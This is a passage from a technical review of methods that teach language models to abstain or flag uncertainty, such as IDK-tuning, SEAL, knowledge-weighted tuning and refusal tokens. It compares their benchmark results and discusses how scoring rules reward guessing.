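A manual study of errors helps to separate these. Cohen and colleagues compared 200 wrong outputs from each of three tuned models, 40 per dataset, with the base models' answers.

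| What happened | Mistral-7B (%) | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters (%) | Pythia, 70 million parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models gave the same wrong answer | 68.5 | 59.5 | 52 |
| The base model was right, the tuned model wrong | 9 | 13.5 | 18.5 |
| Both were wrong, with different answers | 6.5 | 12.5 | 22 |
| The tuned model abstained in ordinary words | 16 | 14.5 | 7.5 |

The sample contains only the errors that remained after tuning and leaves out the wrong answers that [IDK] replaced, so the 68.5% in the first row doesn't mean that IDK-tuning usually has no effect.

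The errors in the second row are the clearest sign of damaged knowledge. For Mistral-7B, they make up 9% of the remaining errors, which occur on about 13.5% of questions on average. This suggests tuning turned a right answer into a wrong one on roughly one question in a hundred. Average recall fell by about six points, so most of the lost answers were probably withheld. This estimate is rough because it is based on 18 outputs and assumes a similar share of such errors in every dataset. The damage was more common in the smaller models, whose predictions changed more overall.

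The last row shows that some of the recorded errors are harmless. The automatic scoring counts outputs such as "unknown" or "mystery" as wrong, although Cohen and colleagues consider them roughly equivalent to [IDK]. Counting them as abstentions would reduce Mistral-7B's remaining wrong answers by about a sixth and slightly raise its precision. Larger models gave such outputs more often.

Blocking [IDK] and counting the right answers again would have settled the matter directly, but the paper reports no such test for the factual questions. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* argues that a refusal token forces a choice between answering and refusing, because it takes the place of the answer. Its method instead places the token after the answer, so a user can see both or suppress the token.

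### How benchmarks score an abstaining model

Recall, as these tests define it, is what most benchmarks call accuracy. A ranking by recall would place IDK-tuned Mistral-7B level with its base model on TriviaQA and below it on the other four datasets. On PopQA, the tuned model would score 15 points lower than the base model, even though it gives 57 wrong answers per 1,000 questions compared with the base model's 645.

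Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that scoring rewards guessing when it gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading instructions, "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

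One proposal is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer then has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer would be one point at a target of 50% and nine points at a target of 90%.

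Even a mild penalty for errors would reverse the ranking in the published results. With one point off for each error, the base model would score −29 per 100 PopQA questions and the tuned model about +15. A penalty of 0.3 points would put the tuned model ahead on all five datasets. But at a target of 90%, the tuned model would score about −31 on PopQA, worse than a model that never answered, because its precision there is only 78%. The published method has a fixed level of caution and can't adjust to a target given in the instructions, although a program could adjust it by setting a threshold on the probability of [IDK].

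The same scoring choices matter when used as training rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" while training two models by reinforcement learning on MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical question set. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41.0% of questions and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its accuracy also fell somewhat. The smaller Granite-3.3-2B almost never abstained at a reward of −0.5 and abstained on every question at 0.3.

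On open-ended questions, the rewards did not reduce hallucination. The models rarely produced "I don't know" initially, so training had too few examples to reinforce. An IDK-tuned model would already produce such responses, so it might respond better to a change in scoring, but Cohen and colleagues did not follow IDK-tuning with reinforcement learning.

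## Using the token in generated text, and the cost to fluency

In the factual tests, the model completed a single sentence with either an answer or [IDK]. In a summary or an essay, the model could produce [IDK] at hundreds of positions, including many where it isn't missing a fact.

### Why [IDK] appears in ordinary prose

IDK-tuning raises the probability of [IDK] both where the model lacks a fact and where many continuations are acceptable, as after "Vänern is". Cohen and colleagues concede that [IDK] is very likely to appear in longer text. Even if a model chose [IDK] at only 1% of positions, independently of one another, a 200-token passage would contain at least one [IDK] about 87% of the time. In the interview with the Hasso Plattner Institute, Dobler said that some questions have several correct answers and that a story has no defined right or wrong, so a commercial system would have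 to cover many uses.

It is also unclear what a program should do when [IDK] appears in the middle of a sentence. During IDK-tuning, [IDK] occurs only in the targets, not in the input, so a program that left it in the text and kept generating would give the model input it was never trained on. The program could instead stop, delete the sentence, look up the missing fact or take the next most probable token. Only the last option always produces a complete text, but it hides the model's uncertainty from the reader.

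Cohen and colleagues have not tested their idea of restricting the objective to named entities (such as people, places and organisations), but there is reason to expect it to help. Suppose a name follows "Vänern is" in a tenth of cases, as in "Vänern is Sweden's largest lake". The objective would apply only in those cases, so with a cap of one half, the average target for [IDK] at that point could not exceed 0.05. A name almost always follows "Vänern is the largest lake in", so the training signal would remain there. The restriction would not help where many names are acceptable, such as after "The story begins in".

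### The summarisation test

To test whether IDK-tuning damages other abilities, Cohen and colleagues had Mistral-7B summarise legal documents, Reddit posts and technical specifications for 5G networks. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and ignored [IDK]. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, where higher is better, and includes the control model from the factual tests.

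| Model | Legal documents | Reddit posts | 5G specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5 | 14.1 | 37.2 |
| Control on the same text | 17.4 | 14.1 | 37.3 |
| IDK-tuned model | 17.2 | 14.0 | 36.9 |

The IDK-tuned model scored lowest on all three datasets, but never by more than 0.4 points. Without error bars, it is hard to tell whether such small differences are real. The paper also reports that the models became very slightly worse at predicting text from The Pile during tuning, so a slight general decline is plausible. The introduction says IDK-tuning does not harm long text generation, but the limitations section says it may do so slightly, which fits the results better.

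Because the test ignored [IDK], it measured only damage to the model's other predictions. It doesn't show how often [IDK] would have interrupted a summary, or whether it would have appeared at the doubtful facts. Summarisation would be a poor test of where [IDK] appears, because the source document supplies most of the facts.

ROUGE-L doesn't measure fluency either. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the generated text and in a human reference. If the reference is "The lake is in Sweden", then "The lake is in Norway" matches four of the five words, while the correct and fluent "Sweden contains it" matches only one. The scores show that the tuned model's summaries overlap with the references about as much as before tuning, but the summaries could still be slightly less readable.

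A model that abstains well on short questions may not do so in long answers. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark covering both formats, found that models struggle to express uncertainty in words in long answers. Training helped, but a mismatch between the two formats remained, and none of the methods tested worked well on both.

### SEAL: a penalty that never appears in the text

Huang and colleagues found a way to use such a token in long text without interrupting it. Their method, SEAL, addresses a problem in supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on example questions and answers. If the examples contain facts the model never learned, it may learn to answer confidently without knowing the answer. SEAL adds a rejection token and calculates its share of the target with the same formula as IDK-tuning, also capped at one half. They trained on 10,000 short and 2,000 long question-and-answer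 pairs based on Wikipedia.

When the model generates an answer, the program never outputs the rejection token but uses its probability to choose between possible answers. It relies on beam search, which develops several partial answers in parallel (eight in SEAL) and keeps those with the best scores. The score of an answer with T tokens is:

score = ln p(answer) − w × (1/T) × Σ ln(1 / (1 − p(reject)))

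The sum runs over all positions in the answer, and the penalty weight w is 1. Suppose two four-token answers have log-probabilities of −2.00 and −2.10. If the first has a rejection probability of 0.5 at one token and zero elsewhere, its penalty is 0.69/4, or 0.17, and its score falls to −2.17. The second answer has no penalty, so its score stays at −2.10 and it ranks higher.

As printed, the formula averages the penalty, but not the log-probability, over the length of the answer. The penalty for the same doubtful token in a 100-token answer would therefore be only 0.007. A single invented date in a biography would hardly affect the choice, although doubt spread over many tokens still would.

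On PopQA, Llama-3-8B answered 33.2% of questions correctly before fine-tuning, 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 39% with SEAL. With SEAL's training but greedy decoding, it answered 36.3% correctly, so training accounts for about four points of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. The rest came with the new decoding, which both replaced greedy decoding with beam search and added the penalty, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The two Mistral models in the study, however, both scored lower on PopQA with SEAL than before any fine-tuning.

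SEAL answered every question in this test, so its gains came from better answers rather than from abstention. Its scores therefore measure something different from the precision of an IDK-tuned model.

For long answers, Huang and colleagues asked for biographies and measured the share of individual claims that Wikipedia supports. They also used LongFact, a test that combines the precision and recall of factual claims. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

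| Model | Supported claims in biographies (%) | Correct claims per biography | LongFact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.1 | 29.3 | 68.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.0 | 13.9 | 64.5 |
| SEAL | 29.8 | 17.7 | 67.2 |

SEAL recovered about 60% of the loss in supported claims and in LongFact F1. It still scored below the untuned model on both measures, as it did for the two Mistral models. It therefore reduces the harm from fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, but these results do not show that it makes long text more accurate than the untuned model's.

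Huang and colleagues also applied SEAL's training to general instruction data, which gives better evidence about writing quality than ROUGE-L. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the three models' win rates by 0.04 to 0.68 points on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges whole responses, and their scores by 0.24 to 0.48 points on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow instructions. These gains are tiny, but the results show no sign that the training objective harms normal responses.

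### SEAL's refusal variant

In another version, the program lets the model output the rejection token. When it does, the program discards everything written so far and has the model produce a standard refusal. In one example, the user asks who wrote the lyrics to "He Ain't Heavy, He's My Brother". The dataset lists Bobby Scott as the answer, although he wrote the music and Bob Russell wrote the lyrics. A model with ordinary fine-tuning names Bob Dylan. The SEAL model gets as far as "written by", outputs the rejection token and then says it is not sure.

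This depends on the token separating known from unknown questions, which it did fairly well on PopQA. But the published figure for known questions is how often the token's probability was below 0.1, while the figure for unknown questions is how often it ranked in the top three. Greedy decoding outputs only the top-ranked token, so the 77.8% figure for unknown questions is not a refusal rate. Huang and colleagues also rewrote these questions by hand so that the answer began at the next token.

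R-Tuning is an earlier method that trains a model to express uncertainty on questions it could not answer. At caps from 0.5 to 0.8, the refusal variant of SEAL answered more known questions correctly than R-Tuning and refused more unknown ones. Raising the cap made the model refuse more often and answer somewhat fewer known questions correctly.

Discarding the whole response makes sense for a one-sentence answer. In a biography, one doubtful date would delete a page of mostly correct text.

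### Placing the token after the answer

Knowledge-weighted tuning, the method in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, puts its "don't know" token after the answer, so the model estimates its certainty after writing the whole response. For example, when asked where the host of a television programme was born, a tuned model responds "Glasgow, Scotland" and adds the token.

The method first estimates how reliably the base model answers each training question. The model answers each question five times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and a larger model compares each response with the correct answer. The share of correct responses is the knowledge score. Questions with a score of 1 get full weight in fine-tuning. Those with a score of 0 get a sixth of that, and their training answers also end with the "don't know" token.

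A test of the token's position supports the argument for waiting. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, a model that placed the token before its answer flagged 45.2% of its correct answers as uncertain, compared with 21.6% when the token came at the end. On HaluEval, a general question set, the share fell from 26.8% to 11.4% with the same change. The token accompanies an answer in both versions, so the test does not directly examine a token that replaces the uncertain word, as [IDK] does.

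The paper does compare its method with SEAL, using Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. One of its measures is nAUPC, which combines two scores, each with a reward or penalty α:

- The first score is the share of answers that are right and unflagged, plus α times the share that are wrong and flagged.
- The second is the share that are right and unflagged, minus α times the share that are right and flagged.

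The nAUPC is the average product of the two scores as α goes from 0 to 1. The last two columns of the table follow from the paper's published rates but do not appear in the paper.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy (%) | nAUPC | Right and unflagged (% of questions) | Wrong and unflagged (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, knowledge-weighted | 29.8 | 11.3 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| HaluEval, SEAL | 27.9 | 11.3 | 27.9 | 46.9 |
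| MedQA, knowledge-weighted | 18.5 | 4.3 | 14.5 | 39.9 |
| MedQA, SEAL | 18.3 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 54.1 |
| SciQ, knowledge-weighted | 62.6 | 38.1 | 60.3 | 29.1 |
| SciQ, SEAL | 62.6 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 32.8 |

SEAL had the higher nAUPC on MedQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. On the two datasets unlike the training data, it was ahead on SelfAware (11.1 to 9.9) and slightly behind on RefuNQ (5.4 to 5.7). The paper discounts these results because it counts every SEAL response containing the token as wrong. SEAL therefore never loses points for flagging a right answer, and the paper concludes that SEAL's nAUPC mostly reflects accuracy. That conclusion is only partly true, because SEAL still gains from flagging its mistakes. When no right answers are flagged, nAUPC equals a × (a + f/2), where a is the share of right answers and f is the share of flagged wrong answers.

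The accuracy comparison is biased in the other direction. Knowledge-weighted tuning gets credit for a right answer even when the model flags it as uncertain, but SEAL can't, because its token replaces the answer. Accuracy was 30.9% for knowledge-weighted tuning and 27.0% for SEAL on SelfAware, and 21.5% and 17.5% on RefuNQ. If only unflagged right answers count, SEAL is more accurate on SelfAware, at 27.0% compared with about 25.6%, and the two are nearly equal on RefuNQ.

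Knowledge-weighted tuning left fewer wrong answers unflagged than SEAL did, especially on HaluEval, where 46% of its unflagged answers were right, compared with 37% of SEAL's. On MedQA and SciQ, the gap was only one or two points. The methods also flagged different shares of their answers. On HaluEval, knowledge-weighted tuning left 57% unflagged and SEAL left 75%. Determining which method better separates right answers from wrong ones would require comparing them when both leave the same share unflagged.

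The paper also measures how far fine-tuning moves a model's predictions from those of the base model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The average was 3.69 for knowledge-weighted tuning, 3.91 for ordinary fine-tuning and 4.01 for SEAL, although SEAL had the lowest value on SciQ. The paper takes this as a sign that its method better preserves the original model. But KL divergence is weak evidence of a loss of fluency, because moving probability to a new token raises it even if all the other predictions keep their proportions. Giving the token a probability of 0.1 adds about 0.105, roughly the average gap between SEAL and ordinary fine-tuning.

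Knowledge-weighted tuning needs questions with known answers and repeated sampling, whereas IDK-tuning works on any text. The 8,000 HaluEval training questions require 40,000 responses, and the larger model must check each one. These experiments tested SEAL rather than IDK-tuning, which trains on far more text and comes before fine-tuning. They also used mostly short answers. A reader who saw one token at the end of a long biography would know that something in it is doubtful, but not which claim.

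### Tokens for refusing and for pausing

A token at the start of a response suits problems that are visible in the request. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3 8B to begin each response with a "refuse" or "respond" token, followed by a normal message. The message still has complete sentences, and developers can compare the probability of the "refuse" token with a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals without retraining.

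The researchers also trained separate tokens for five kinds of request, including unsafe and incomplete ones, so that a developer could adjust each kind separately. The labels came from datasets of requests that a model should refuse, not from the model's own mistakes. A model can often recognise a request for news from after its training cutoff before it writes anything, so deciding early is less of a drawback here than for a question about an obscure person's birthday.

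*Catch Your Breath* uses a "don't know" output for another purpose, to request more computation before the next word. Galashov and colleagues place up to three pause tokens after each ordinary token in the input. At each step, the model can predict the next word or output "don't know" and continue to the next pause. They attribute this uncertainty to unfinished processing of the context, not to a missing fact.

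Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 10.67 after ordinary fine-tuning, 10.36 with pauses and the usual loss, and 10.13 when it could choose when to answer. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 47.6% without pauses to 53.9%.

In this design, it does little harm if the model pauses merely because many different words could come next. The model rarely paused after fragments such as "didn", which have an obvious continuation, but often paused after plural nouns such as "students", which almost anything can follow. An unnecessary pause uses some computation and space in the context window, but the reader never sees it, whereas an unnecessary [IDK] leaves a gap in the sentence.

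### Abstaining without a special token

Roi Cohen and Gerard de Melo have since worked on making models depend less on remembered facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (*Knowledgeless Language Models*, 2026) trained models from scratch on text in which placeholders such as PERSON184 replaced most names. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens of this text answered 3.7% of LAMA questions from memory, compared with 33.8% for a matching model trained on the original text. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the placeholder-trained model scored 56.7% on SQuAD and the matching model scored 49.8%.

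To teach these models to abstain in ordinary words, the researchers fine-tuned each one on part of the training questions, tested it on the rest, and replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know the answer" for a second round of fine-tuning. On LAMA, the models without names averaged 73.6% precision and 22.8% recall, compared with 52.7% and 19.9% for the standard models. This approach suits a system that looks up its facts, but not one that must answer from memory.

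The same work suggests how well a named-entity filter for [IDK] might perform. The program that located the names missed an estimated 10–13% of them, mostly rare ones, which a model is least likely to know. The researchers also deliberately left dates and numbers in place, so an [IDK] filter built the same way would not cover birthdays.

Another option is to let the model answer as usual and discard the doubtful answers afterwards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared this with TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to abstain, at equal coverage on three factual datasets. TruthRL made fewer errors, but mainly because training had improved its answers. It was little better than a strong selection method at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study did not test special tokens, but SEAL's results on PopQA also came from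 better answers.

Current models can also abstain when a prompt offers the option. *FinCutBench* (2026) gave models multiple-choice financial questions about January to September 2026, with and without an "I don't know" option. Without that option, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 53.8% of the time. With it, the model abstained on 96.4% of questions and was right on 98.4% of the rest. Per 1,000 questions, its wrong answers fell from 462 to about one, and its right answers from 538 to 35. GPT-5.6 Terra, given the same option, abstained on 63.7% of questions and was right on only 52.2% of the rest.
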